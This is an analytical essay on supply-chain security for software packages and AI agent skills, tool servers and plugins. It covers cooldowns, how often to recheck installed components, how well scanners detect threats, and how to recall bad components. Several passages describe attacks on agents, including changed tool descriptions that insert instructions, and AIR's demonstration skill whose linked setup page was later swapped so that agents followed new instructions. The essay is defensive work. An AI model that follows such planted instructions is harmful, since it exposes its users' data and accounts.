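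Nobody has shown which cooldown length is best. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's update program. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted a cooldown, and 64.3% of the default delays they had set were seven days. This is weak evidence that seven days is best, because the choice may partly reflect the settings of checking tools. Of the 75 projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security, 43 did so because of a warning from a checking tool, and one such tool, zizmor, flags any cooldown shorter than seven days unless configured otherwise.

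The wait should probably be longer for skills than for packages, because fewer people check new skills.

### Which tools have a cooldown

Most of the package managers for JavaScript and Python added cooldowns within a few months of each other. Willison (2026) gives these versions:

| Package manager | Language | Cooldown since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 10.16, Yarn 4.10 | JavaScript | September 2025 |
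| Bun 1.3 | JavaScript | October 2025 |
| Deno 2.6 | JavaScript | December 2025 |
| uv 0.9.17 | Python | December 2025 |
| npm 11.10 | JavaScript | February 2026 |
| pip 26.1 | Python | April 2026 |

The dates for uv and pip refer to cooldowns set as a number of days. Both tools could already exclude packages published after a fixed date.

Users usually have to turn the cooldown on, but Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 2026. Recent versions of pnpm wait one day, according to eranation, who maintains a tool for setting up cooldowns. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours (GitHub, 2026), which would have been too short for LiteLLM or axios.

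Local tool servers from npm or PyPI are ordinary packages, so these settings can cover them. But a setting in one project's files doesn't apply when an agent application starts a server from outside that project. Dreizler also sets the cooldown for the whole user account. It is worth checking that the agent application picks up that setting.

Skills have much less support. Since September 2026, the skills.sh installer has been able to fetch a skill at an exact commit (one recorded state of its repository), and since November its lock file has pinned skills to the installed commit. Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no cooldown among the changes from August to November.

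The nearest thing to a cooldown for skills is probably to use Renovate with APM, Microsoft's package manager for skills and other agent components. APM's lock file pins each package to an exact commit, according to GitHub's *APM Dependencies*. Renovate's *APM* says that Renovate can update APM packages that are pinned to a tag, a named version in a repository. Renovate's cooldown should therefore work for skills on GitHub, but it has a serious weakness. Renovate dates a GitHub tag by its commit, and an attacker can backdate the commit because its date comes from the author's computer.

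Other agent tools offer parts of a solution:

- **OpenCode** has an add-on that holds back package versions until they are three days old, according to pkgstats' *opencode-update-guard*.
- **Cursor**, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets team administrators delay extensions by a set number of hours, according to a reply to jsimecek, in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*.
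- **Claude Code**, Anthropic's coding agent, lets plugin authors limit the versions of other plugins that theirs depends on. By default, such a dependency follows the latest version, as Claude Code's documentation warns.

### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who use a cooldown depend on people who don't to get hacked first. If everyone waited a week, the first victims might just appear a week later.

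Woodruff replies that security companies scan new releases without waiting for victims and compete to report malware first. The owner of a hijacked package may also notice a release they didn't make. The July attacker's PyPI packages support this reply, since researchers spotted both within two hours even though they were new. The LiteLLM case supports the objection, because thirteen users reported it. So does the xz backdoor, which was discovered when someone already running it noticed slow logins. A universal cooldown would therefore probably delay some discoveries but not most. Woodruff regards widespread cooldowns as a test of whether the scanners are as good as their makers claim.

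The free-rider essay proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would show each new version to scanners and volunteers for a few days before offering it to the public. The Linux distribution Debian already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and an automatic message to all of a package's maintainers could expose a stolen account before anyone installs the release. The essay's author also wants a queue for skills and plans one for a public collection of instructions that agents write for each other.

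Cursor already has a similar step, in which its staff review every update to a plugin in the official marketplace before users receive it, according to *Plugin Update & Version Management*. An organisation can also enforce a delay in its own copy of a registry. AWS's *package version age gating* suggests a delay of 3 to 7 days, and warns against measuring a package's age from the date it was copied, because an old package would then look new.

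### Attackers who wait too

Malicious code can stay inactive until the usual cooldown ends. Datadog expects patient attackers to do this and notes that code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation. *on dependency cooldowns* therefore rejects Woodruff's estimate. The ten attackers in his sample assumed that victims would update quickly, and nobody knows what they would have done if victims had waited.

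Woodruff accepts that his figures describe the past and that every defence gets weaker once attackers adapt to it. He would have considered a cooldown worthwhile even if it had stopped half as many attacks, which seems reasonable for a measure that takes so little effort. Attackers who delay their malicious code until the cooldown ends also take a risk, because a scanner can still find the inactive code and the real maintainer has more time to notice the unauthorised release. A scanner can also run the package with the clock set forward to trigger the code, although the code could check the true date online.

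The delay gives much less protection against a malicious maintainer, as in the xz case. Nobody else expects to approve that person's releases, so an unexpected release makes nobody suspicious.

### Late security fixes

A cooldown on every update also delays security fixes. Attackers reached the Langflow decoys within 20 hours of the advisory, so even a one-day wait could be too long. *dependency cooldown considered harmful* uses a simulation to argue that the delay does more harm than good. In the simulation, an eight-day cooldown prevents as much harm as it causes only if a malicious release is rated about 12,000 times as damaging as an unpatched flaw.

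That result depends on the assumption that every security fix has to wait. Renovate and Dependabot both let security updates through immediately, which removes most of the harm counted in the simulation. But they can't identify a fix as a security update until an advisory is published, and Robinson and colleagues advise maintainers to fix flaws before disclosing them. The resulting delay matters if an attacker works out the flaw by reading the fix.

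The exemption also gives attackers a way around the cooldown. Someone who controls a package could report a flaw in an older version and present the malicious release as the fix. Woodruff notes that a maintainer normally has to approve a GitHub advisory, which stops an attacker who has only a stolen upload key but not one who has taken over the whole account. In the discussion of Woodruff's post, one of Renovate's developers suggests a compromise in which the update program proposes the fix at once, but the package manager blocks installation until a person overrides the cooldown. That person can first compare the release with the advisory, which delays the fix only for as long as the check takes.

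### Changes that create no new version

A cooldown requires a dated list of versions and a way to keep using an old one. Some components offer neither. For example, the July attacker changed the skills on skills.sh without creating a new release, so a cooldown would have had no release age to check. Even a version number may not always refer to the same code, because a repository's owner can move an existing tag. *Dependency cooldowns* recommends pinning to a commit or to a digest, a fingerprint of the content, because changed content has a different fingerprint.

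Neither kind of pin works for a remote tool server, because its code stays with the operator. The user can't look up when that code last changed or ask for last week's version. In a sample configuration in Microsoft's *APM*, a package of skills has the version tag v1.0.0, while GitHub's remote tool server has only a name and a connection type. A registry may give a remote server a version number, but that number applies to the registry's entry, and the operator can change the code without changing the number.

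The website component polyfill.io is a close precedent for remote tool servers. Websites loaded its script directly from a web address, and after the address changed hands, the new owner could alter the script for all of them at once. Dreizler puts the window at about four months, the longest on his list, and a cooldown would not have shortened it. Users of a remote tool server can benefit from a cooldown only if the operator publishes the server as a package and they run that package locally.

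## How often to check installed components

A cooldown applies only to new versions, so someone also has to keep checking the components already in use. The four available kinds of check find different flaws, and only some suit a fixed schedule.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can find | What it can't find | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the inventory against advisories | Flaws and malware that someone has published | Anything not yet published | When an advisory appears, or at least daily |
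| Scan the files again | Malicious code or instructions in the installed copy | Changes on remote servers and linked web pages | When the files or the scanner change |
| Compare tool descriptions with the approved copy | Tools that a server has added, removed or described differently | New code behind an old description | At every connection |
| Watch behaviour at run time | Unexpected connections, file access or answers | Behaviour that hasn't occurred yet | Continuously |

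The first check compares the names and versions of installed components with vulnerability databases such as OSV. A version that passed yesterday can fail today because of a new advisory. Attackers reached the Langflow decoys 20 hours after the advisory. A daily check has an 83% chance of running within 20 hours of an advisory published at a random time, compared with 12% for a weekly check.

Matching against advisories covers very few skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* reports that a dependency scanner could run on only 3,188 of ClawHub's 48,682 skills (6.5%), because most of the others declare no dependencies. A clean result for a skill that declares none means only that the scanner had nothing to compare.

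The second check is a scan of the installed copy's code and text. A rule-based scanner will produce the same result again if neither the files nor its rules have changed, so it is more useful to compare the files' fingerprints regularly and rescan when one changes. Files can change without anyone installing an update. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the Snyk report that confirmed 76 malicious skills, describes a skill from Moltbook, a social network for agents, with instructions for agents to look for a newer version every few hours and overwrite the skill's own files with it.

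The third check covers tool servers, which send each connecting agent a list of their tools with a description and an input format for each. The model reads these descriptions, so an attacker who changes one can insert instructions for the model. *MCP-38* reports that MCP clients do not alert users to such changes, so a separate program has to store the approved list and compare it with the server's current list. That program must get the list from the server itself, because Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the official registry's 72,606 version records.

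Most of the differences a check finds will be harmless. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

Checking only the servers that change most often would save little work and miss most changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked changes to the official registry's short server descriptions, which are separate from the tool descriptions, for 89 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had changed before, so there was little to rank them by. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a server whenever its fingerprint changes and regularly checking the whole catalogue.

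Bharti counted 38.7 description changes a day among 18,966 servers. At that rate, an organisation with 50 servers would have one change to review about every ten days. The first version of Bharti's paper gave a figure of about 20 a day because Bharti had counted servers that changed at least once, which left out repeat changes and new servers. Workload estimates should therefore use the number of changes rather than the number of servers that changed.

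The fourth check is the only one that can find new code behind an unchanged description. One way is to resend the same test requests to a tool and compare the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) did this with 59 tools, after measuring how much each tool's answers normally vary. Within 24 hours, the answers of four tools had changed by more than their normal variation, but three of those tools belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change. Test requests can also miss code that attacks only in response to particular inputs, so they don't replace monitoring of real use.

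When a server doesn't answer a check, the record should show "unknown", not a pass. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of working remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Some of the servers that stopped working may come back with different code, so the agent should not reconnect to them without a new comparison.

### The average delay

Suppose that a check runs every *T* days and has a probability *p* of finding a given flaw each time. A flaw that arrives at a random moment waits *T*/2 days on average for the first check. Finding it takes 1/*p* checks on average, which adds another 1/*p* − 1 intervals:

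mean delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Chance of finding the flaw per check | Weekly checks | Daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 50% | 10.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 66.5 days | 9.5 days |

Frequent checks can make up for a poor scanner. A daily check that finds a flaw only 25% of the time takes an average of 3.5 days to raise an alert, the same as a weekly check that never misses. The component then stays in place until someone acts on the alert.

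### The cheapest interval

More frequent checks cost more, so the best interval balances their cost against the loss they prevent. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the number of flaws that arrive per day, and *h* the loss per day from each flaw until a check finds it. The total cost per day is then

c/T + r h T (1/p − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

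T = √( c / (r h (1/p − 1/2)) )

Suppose a check costs $50, a new flaw appears every 100 days on average (r = 0.01), and each undetected flaw causes a loss of $2,000 a day. If the check always finds the flaw, the cheapest interval is √(50/10) ≈ 2.2 days. If it finds the flaw half the time, the interval is √(50/30) ≈ 1.3 days. The total cost is about $45 a day in the first case and $77 in the second, so it is worth paying up to about $32 a day more for the perfect scanner.

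Nobody knows *r* and *h* precisely, but the best interval is not very sensitive to them. If the true loss is four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long as the calculated one. Using an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%. The formula is therefore good enough to choose between daily and weekly checks, but there is little point in using it to choose between 2.2 and 2.5 days.

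### When more checks don't help

Both formulas assume that each check has an independent chance of finding the flaw. But a scanner that finds half of all malicious components may find the same half every time. Four checks would then leave 50% of the components undetected, rather than the 6% expected if the scanner's misses were random.

Permanent misses also change the best interval. More frequent checks can reduce the loss only from flaws that the scanner is able to find, so the calculation should use half the arrival rate and p = 1:

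T = √( 50 / (0.005 × 2,000 × 0.5) ) ≈ 3.2 days

With the same 50% detection rate, checks are therefore needed every 1.3 days if the misses are random and every 3.2 days if they are permanent. In the second case, the money saved by checking less often is better spent on a different kind of check.

Real scanners have both kinds of miss. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* tested scanners that use a language model by running them three times on the same skills. On one set of skills from public registries, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict between runs for 64.3% of the skills. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would have given 75%. Cisco's skill-scanner changed its verdict for 16.3% of the same set and for fewer than 7% of the skills in each of the other sets.

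Other misses have causes that rescanning can't remove. In 39 cases, skill-scanner did not pass a skill's instructions to the language model because the text was too long. In 92 others, a scanner called skill-vetter detected the malicious instructions but let the skill through because it contained no executable code. Running skill-vetter again might change some of those verdicts, but changing its rule about executable code would be more reliable.

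The assumption of a steady daily loss can also be wrong. When a package steals credentials during installation, *h* should include only the loss that a later check can still prevent. If that loss is $200 a day instead of $2,000, the cheapest interval for a perfect scanner grows from 2.2 to 7.1 days, even though the package is just as dangerous. Protection then has to come mainly from measures taken before installation, such as a scan or a cooldown.

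The expected loss from an accidental flaw can also jump. It may be almost zero while nobody knows about the flaw, then large from the day its advisory appears. No fixed interval between checks suits both periods, so the first check should run whenever an advisory comes out.

### How much scanners find

Screening by a registry leaves some malicious skills in place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries with a new detector and reviewed everything it flagged by hand. They confirmed 400 malicious skills, including 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already screened their skills:

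| Registry | Skills collected | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 230 | 0.61% |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 25 | 0.07% |
| skills.sh | 30,789 | 7 | 0.02% |

*p* can't be calculated from these numbers, because nobody knows how many malicious skills the registries' scanners had already stopped. The gap between ClawHub and skills.sh may reflect how many attackers chose each registry rather than how well each one screens skills. Some of the 262 may also be skills that a registry had flagged but left online. When the paper came out, the registries had not confirmed the findings.

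Estimating *p* requires a test on skills known to be malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Detection rates ranged from 8.7% to 98.4%. The best configuration, from the software company Sentry, also flagged 937 of the benign skills.

A scanner's detection rate depends heavily on the attacks in the test. VirusTotal found 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 that came from public registries. Two accounts published 81% of those 703, and most of them delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus programs recognise well. Guo and colleagues generated almost all the other skills in the test set to cover other kinds of attack. The higher figure therefore describes protection against one past campaign and the lower one against a mix of attacks that the researchers chose, but future attackers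 may use a different mix from either.

AI-Infra-Guard has a similar weakness. It found 99.2% of the attacks in program code but only 74.8% of those written as instructions to the agent.

*Demystifying Detectors* tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's own rule-based engine found 7.4% of the malicious skills and flagged no benign ones. ClawHub also runs other scanners, so 7.4% is not the registry's overall detection rate. The best scanner in the test, skill-vetter with the open model Qwen3.6, found 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. On a benchmark the researchers had not used before, the same combination found only about 29%. Newer models may do better, but a single published detection rate is still a poor guide to how well a scanner will detect the next attack.

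Vendors' own detection figures need particular care. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's most serious alerts caught 90% to 100% of the malicious skills they had confirmed. But they had found those skills by reviewing what Snyk's scanner flagged, so skills that the scanner missed were unlikely to be in the sample. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Snyk's Agent Scan found 77.2% of the malicious skills from public registries and 28.7% of the full set.

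### A skill that changed after its review

In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated why reviewing a component only at installation is not enough. It published a harmless skill that sent agents to an outside web page for setup instructions (The Hacker News, 2026). Scanners examined the skill while the page was still genuine and marked the skill safe. After people had installed it, AIR changed the page, and agents followed the new instructions. In this demonstration, the instructions only made agents report the user's email address.

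AIR is the only source for the claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of them. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR, so it adds no independent evidence. AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time and had a commercial interest in a high figure.

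The weakness exists whether or not AIR's numbers are accurate, because the scanners examined only the files in the package and other researchers had already demonstrated the problem with outside links. Even a perfect scanner would have passed the skill at installation, because the harmful instructions did not exist yet.

Later scans of the files would have found nothing either, since the files never changed. Monitoring the agent's behaviour could have revealed the attack when the agent downloaded and ran a script from an unfamiliar address. An operator can also save a copy of every linked page and regularly compare it with the live version, but a web server can send one page to the checker and another to the agent. Copying the instructions into the skill and removing the link is safer.

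Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found outside content that could control the agent in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and in 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. A rule against links to such content would therefore affect few honest skills and catch a useful share of attacks, but it would miss about four fifths of the malicious skills in their sample.

### False alarms and the work of sorting them

Many registry warnings are false alarms. *Context Matters* reports that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The study checked 2,887 flagged cases to see whether each skill fitted the GitHub project around it, and only 15 still looked suspicious. That number may be too low, because a malicious skill can sit in a convincing project. The July attacker copied Paperclip's whole project, so the malicious skills probably fitted it well.

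Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 skills, 6 of them malicious, which is about the share that Wang and colleagues found on ClawHub. With the error rates from *Demystifying Detectors* and 15 minutes to review each alert, the expected results are:

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Review time |
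|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | 0.4 | 0 | 7 minutes |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 5.6 | 63 | 17 hours |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 5.7 | 177 | 46 hours |

Compared with skill-vetter, skill-scanner would find about one more malicious skill for every 8,000 scanned, at the price of more than 900 additional alerts.

Labour is the main part of *c*. Scanning all 1,000 skills costs a little over $1 in computing with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6, and about $500 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Seventeen hours of review at $60 an hour cost about $1,000.

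Reviewers have to do most of that work only once. If their decision is stored with the skill's fingerprint, they only need to look at what is new in the next scan. When new alerts are one hundredth of the original number, the work per check falls by almost as much, and the best interval between checks shrinks to about a tenth of its previous length. A malicious skill that a reviewer wrongly cleared could stay cleared, so a new advisory or scanner rule should reopen the decision.

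Reviewers can save time by first asking whether the flagged action serves the skill's stated purpose. In *Demystifying Detectors*, 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials or local data. One skill for making phone calls triggered an alert because it sent its access key to the service that issued it. The researchers added guidance on such mistakes to skill-vetter's instructions. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one test set then fell from about 66 to 9 among 150 benign skills, and missed attacks fell from about 11 to 6 among 150 malicious ones.

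Requiring several scanners to agree also reduces false alarms, but it misses many more malicious skills. Guo and colleagues combined Sentry's scanner with one tool for malicious packages and another for malicious instructions. When all three had to agree, they flagged fewer than 2% of the benign skills but only about 36% of the malicious ones.

Sorting alerts about tool servers by severity can put the least reliable ones first. Kraishan checked 42 alerts of each type by hand. Alerts about dependencies without a fixed version, which the scanner rated as low severity, were correct 93% of the time. Alerts about unchecked text in system commands were rated as high severity but were correct only 17% of the time, so a reviewer would have to read about six to find one real flaw. They still deserve attention, because this type of flaw makes up about half of those publicly reported in tool servers,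 but the time needed to read them should be counted as part of the check.

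## Recalling a component that is already installed

A check can find a malicious component, but someone still has to get it off every machine, and a registry's takedown doesn't do that. When Vercel and GitHub removed the July attacker's skills on 2 August 2026, the copies on users' machines stayed where they were. Zenity Labs warned that the instructions might also survive in other repositories and catalogues that had copied them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* told readers that they had to delete the skills by hand. A recall is any action that puts installed copies out of use. A complete one takes seven steps:

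| Step | Who can act | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find every copy | Employer, user | An incident involves a machine that was not on the list |
| Learn of the problem | Registry, maker of the agent software, employer | People still use the component days after the warning |
| Block new installations | Registry, employer | The same code turns up on another machine, perhaps under a new name |
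| Disable installed copies | Maker of the agent software, employer, user | The component still opens connections |
| Remove what it left behind | Employer, user | Strange settings or processes return after a restart |
| Replace exposed credentials | User, employer, the services that issued them | Someone uses an old key after the clean-up |
| Confirm | Employer, user | Unchecked machines count as clean |

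The registry fully controls only one step, blocking new installations. Someone who runs an agent at home, without an IT department, has to do most of the other steps alone.

### Finding every copy

*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that one of the first machines where the LiteLLM attack was discovered had the library only because an MCP plugin in Cursor had brought it in as an indirect dependency. The company FutureSearch noticed the attack because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. A list of the plugins in Cursor would not have included LiteLLM, so a useful inventory has to cover everything the plugins depend on.

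Package names can also be misleading. After deleting the malicious package aiocpa, PyPI warned that the package might appear on disk as "cryptopay", which is also the name of an unrelated PyPI package.

Searching by installation date is risky because accounts of the same attack can disagree on how long it lasted. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, write that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes. If PyPI is right and downloads came at a steady pace, a search limited to the first 40 minutes would miss nearly three quarters of the downloads. Searching for the two malicious version numbers avoids this problem.

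The tools that compile such inventories vary widely in accuracy. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Snapshots to Lifecycle Traces*, followed the packages in 105 open-source projects through five stages, from source code to the running program. They recorded 17,482 exposure instances, each of them a known flaw in a component at one stage, and compared three common inventory tools with their own, SCA-Agent:

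| Tool | Exposure instances found | Share of its reports that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 8.9% | 23% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 70.0% | 34% |
| cdxgen | 99.3% | 36% |
| SCA-Agent | 94.4% | 1% |

The three common tools don't report stages, so the researchers had to assign them. For each programming language, they took the stage at which a tool performed best and assumed that every component it listed was present up to that stage and absent afterwards. A tool that did best at an early stage therefore got no credit for later ones, so Syft's 8.9% doesn't mean that it misses nine out of ten packages on a machine.

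The false reports also matter less in a malware recall than the table suggests. Many concern packages that a project uses during the build but leaves out of the finished program. Druid, one of the projects, had 522 components during the build and 58 at run time. A flaw in one of these packages can't affect the finished program, but a malicious package may already have stolen credentials from the build machine. For a malware recall, cdxgen's long list is therefore more useful than a precise list with gaps.

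SCA-Agent has few misses and few false reports, and takes about five minutes and $0.85 per project. Its own developers ran the comparison, which covered only ordinary software projects. All of these tools look for package records, which a text-only skill doesn't have.

Inventories also miss agents that employees install without approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. Some of those servers were missing from the employer's central inventory. A home-made agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, with no installer for an inventory to record.

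Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows that combines settings files, installed programs and connections to known AI services. In their test with 12 artificial agents on one workstation, a single scan had about a one in three chance of catching an agent that ran intermittently. The detector scans every hour. If each scan has an independent chance, eight scans in a working day catch such an agent with a probability of

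1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 96%

An agent that runs only between scans could still go undetected for months. The tested version of the scanner also read only the settings files in the user's profile, so it missed tool servers declared in a project's own folder.

### Getting the warning to users

A project's own website is not a reliable source of warnings while an attacker controls the project. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the attack. Anyone who watched only that page could have thought the problem was resolved. An employer should therefore also follow the registry and an independent database such as OSV.

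Software can pass on some warnings automatically. PyPI now marks each project as active, archived or quarantined in the index that installers read. Mirrors can read this marker too, which could help with the old problem of mirrors that keep serving malware. But the marker disappears when PyPI deletes the project, so a program that checks installed packages can't rely on it alone. SkillSafe, a competitor of skills.sh, reports that the skills.sh API provides audit results and file fingerprints for skills. An agent application could check the skills on a user's machine against these.

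When the MCP Registry removes a server, it changes the entry's status to "deleted" but normally keeps the rest of the entry readable. The Model Context Protocol project asks operators of catalogues that copy these entries to keep the status up to date, but lets them decide whether to delist the server. If an operator ignores the change, the catalogue's users see the server as before.

### Deletion, withdrawal and quarantine

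Until 2024, PyPI's main response to malware was to delete the whole project. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes deletion as practically irreversible, because staff can reconstruct only part of the data, and only with much effort. This gives staff a reason to investigate before deleting a project, but investigation takes time. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* mentions a 2024 report that took about 6,000 minutes (more than four days) to lead to a removal because it arrived over a holiday weekend.

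PyPI also lets a project's owner withdraw a single version, which is called yanking. Installers then skip it unless someone asks for that exact version. This suits a release that doesn't work, but it is too weak for malware because a project pinned to the bad version still gets it.

Quarantine lets PyPI's staff act before they are certain that a project is malicious. They hide the project from the index that installers use and prevent its owner from changing it. They can later restore the project with its history or delete it. From August to December 2024, they quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project contained obfuscated code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected this after PyPI contacted them.

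PyPI then proposed, in 2024, to quarantine a project automatically after reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. Only one report from ordinary users would count, so fake accounts alone could not get a project quarantined. The automatic system that quarantined telnyx was running by March 2026. PyPI promised to describe the system's final rules separately.

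One disadvantage of quarantine is that it covers all versions of a project. PyPI considered quarantining single releases but postponed the idea as too complex for a rare case. LiteLLM was such a case, and one of its maintainers confirmed in the discussion *Tell HN* that the quarantine "blocks all downloads". At the download rates PyPI published, each minute of quarantine stopped about 780 malicious downloads and 700 to 1,200 clean ones. The quarantine was probably still worthwhile, because users can retry a failed installation but can't undo the theft of a key.

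None of the three measures affects installed copies, whereas remote disabling does:

| Measure | New installations | Installed copies | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a project | Stop | Keep running | Hardly |
| Yanking a version | Stop, except for exact requests | Keep running | Yes |
| Quarantining a project | Stop for all versions | Keep running | Yes |
| Remote disabling | Stop if the store also blocks them | Stop once the application learns of the block | Usually |

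Blocking a malicious component by name works only until the attacker publishes it under another name. On 3 February 2026, the ClawHub registry removed a malicious skill called clawhub that posed as the registry's official command-line tool. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant called clawdhub1 was still active and had almost 100 installations. A block list should therefore also include the publisher's account, the fingerprints of the files and the addresses they contact.

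### What today's registries and agent programs can do

Browsers have disabled installed extensions remotely for years. Chrome and Firefox download lists of blocked extensions and switch off any that match. VS Code removes extensions that Microsoft has listed as malicious. Agent components have much less of this:

| Service | Against new installations | Against installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Marks the entry as deleted | Nothing in its removal policy |
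| ClawHub | Hides, quarantines or revokes the listing | Nothing in its moderation rules |
| skills.sh | Hides flagged skills from search, and can remove a listing | Users can list and remove skills with a command |
| Claude Code | Offers plugins from marketplaces | Can uninstall plugins that a marketplace has dropped |

The MCP Registry tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". It removes malware but not servers with accidental flaws. According to Model Context Protocol, publishers can't remove their own servers either, although the project has discussed changing this.

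Revoking a release on ClawHub affects only its listing. OpenClaw explains that a quarantined or revoked release is not fully available on the public installation pages. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills and sends reports of accidental flaws to the publisher. *Skill Verification*, from the unofficial guide ClawDocs, describes daily rescans of the registry and a command that scans all the skills on a user's machine. A rescan may therefore show that a skill has turned malicious, but someone who installed it earlier finds out only by running a scan.

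A skill flagged on skills.sh may still be installable. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the site hides such a skill from search and its leaderboard, but anyone who opens its page directly can continue past a warning. skills.sh's *skills-cli-usage* (2026) lists commands to show and remove skills already installed, but these help only if the user knows which skill to remove.

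Claude Code comes closest to the browser model. Anthropic describes a plugin marketplace as a catalogue that users add before installing individual plugins from it. An unofficial copy of the program's code, *source dump of claude code*, contains a function that compares installed plugins with the marketplace's current list and uninstalls any that are no longer listed. The comparison runs on the user's machine, so the marketplace doesn't need a record of what each person has installed. Anthropic may have since changed the function.

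The weakness of this design is that a marketplace can drop a plugin for any reason. In December 2025, the software company Tenzir withdrew a harmless Claude Code plugin because it was useful only inside the company's own repository. Tenzir asked users to delete the plugin from their settings themselves (*Meta plugin removed from marketplace*, 2025). Users who see a plugin disappear need to know whether it was removed for a harmless reason or because it was, for example, stealing passwords. According to a comment in the copied code, Claude Code once downloaded a file explaining why plugins were removed, but stopped because the downloads caused about 29.5 million requests to GitHub a week.

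Even a determined user can fail to remove a component. In *There is no way to remove a broken custom plugin*, a Cursor user reports that an imported marketplace with broken plugins was still in the program after they deleted Cursor's folders. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that some settings are stored elsewhere, perhaps with the user's account. If so, deleting the local folders would not complete a recall.

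Disabling a component in the settings may not stop it if it is already running. OpenClaw, for example, keeps the list of available skills it had when the session began, so the user also has to end the session. A remote tool server has no local program to stop, so the user or employer has to remove its address from the agent, block the connection and cancel any access the server received to other accounts.

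### The case against remote disabling

An agent that loses a tool halfway through a task can do damage. If its database server disappears while it is moving customer records, some records may end up in two places and others in none. Some operators would therefore rather decide for themselves when to stop a component. While they wait, however, malware can steal more with every call.

Let *q* be the probability that a suspected component really is malicious, *L* the loss that disabling it would prevent, and *B* the damage from disabling a harmless one. Disabling the component is worthwhile if

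q × L > (1 − q) × B

PyPI restored one of about 140 quarantined projects. If the other 139 were all malicious, *q* is about 99.3%, and disabling is worthwhile unless *B* is more than 139 times *L*. The figure could be lower for agent components. PyPI's staff chose those projects by hand, and most malware on PyPI comes in new packages whose removal interrupts nobody's work.

When a component's flaw is accidental, it is usually better to leave the component on. In the test by Ji and colleagues, only 5 of the 303 known flaws in installed packages had an effect during normal tasks. Disabling every affected package would have interrupted a lot of work to prevent very little harm. A warning and an update are better, except when attackers are already exploiting the flaw and no working fix exists, as happened with Langflow.

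A mistaken recall can affect millions of people at once. In February 2025, Microsoft removed two popular VS Code extensions, Material Theme and its icon set, because it mistook disguised code in them for malware. The extensions had about nine million installations between them, and the editor disabled them on users' machines. Microsoft restored them the following month and apologised. Disguised code was also the reason for the one quarantine that PyPI reversed, so disguised code alone should probably not be enough to switch off installed copies. Disabling a component without deleting its files makes a mistake easier to correct, and it preserves evidence if the suspicion was right.

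False reports are another danger. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began to hide any skill that more than three users had reported. If hiding a listing also disabled every installed copy, four accounts could shut down a competitor's skill everywhere. One way to prevent this is PyPI's proposal, under which ordinary users could not trigger a quarantine without a trusted researcher. But the proposal gives a small group of researchers a lot of influence, and a company whose component they report by mistake would need a quick way to appeal.

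The objection that recall centralizes power is harder to answer. A company that can disable any component could use that power against a competitor, or a government could order the company to use it. An attacker who took over the block list could switch off security tools. The maker of an agent application already has some of this power, since its next update can change which components the application runs, but it would be new for a registry that has no program on users' machines.

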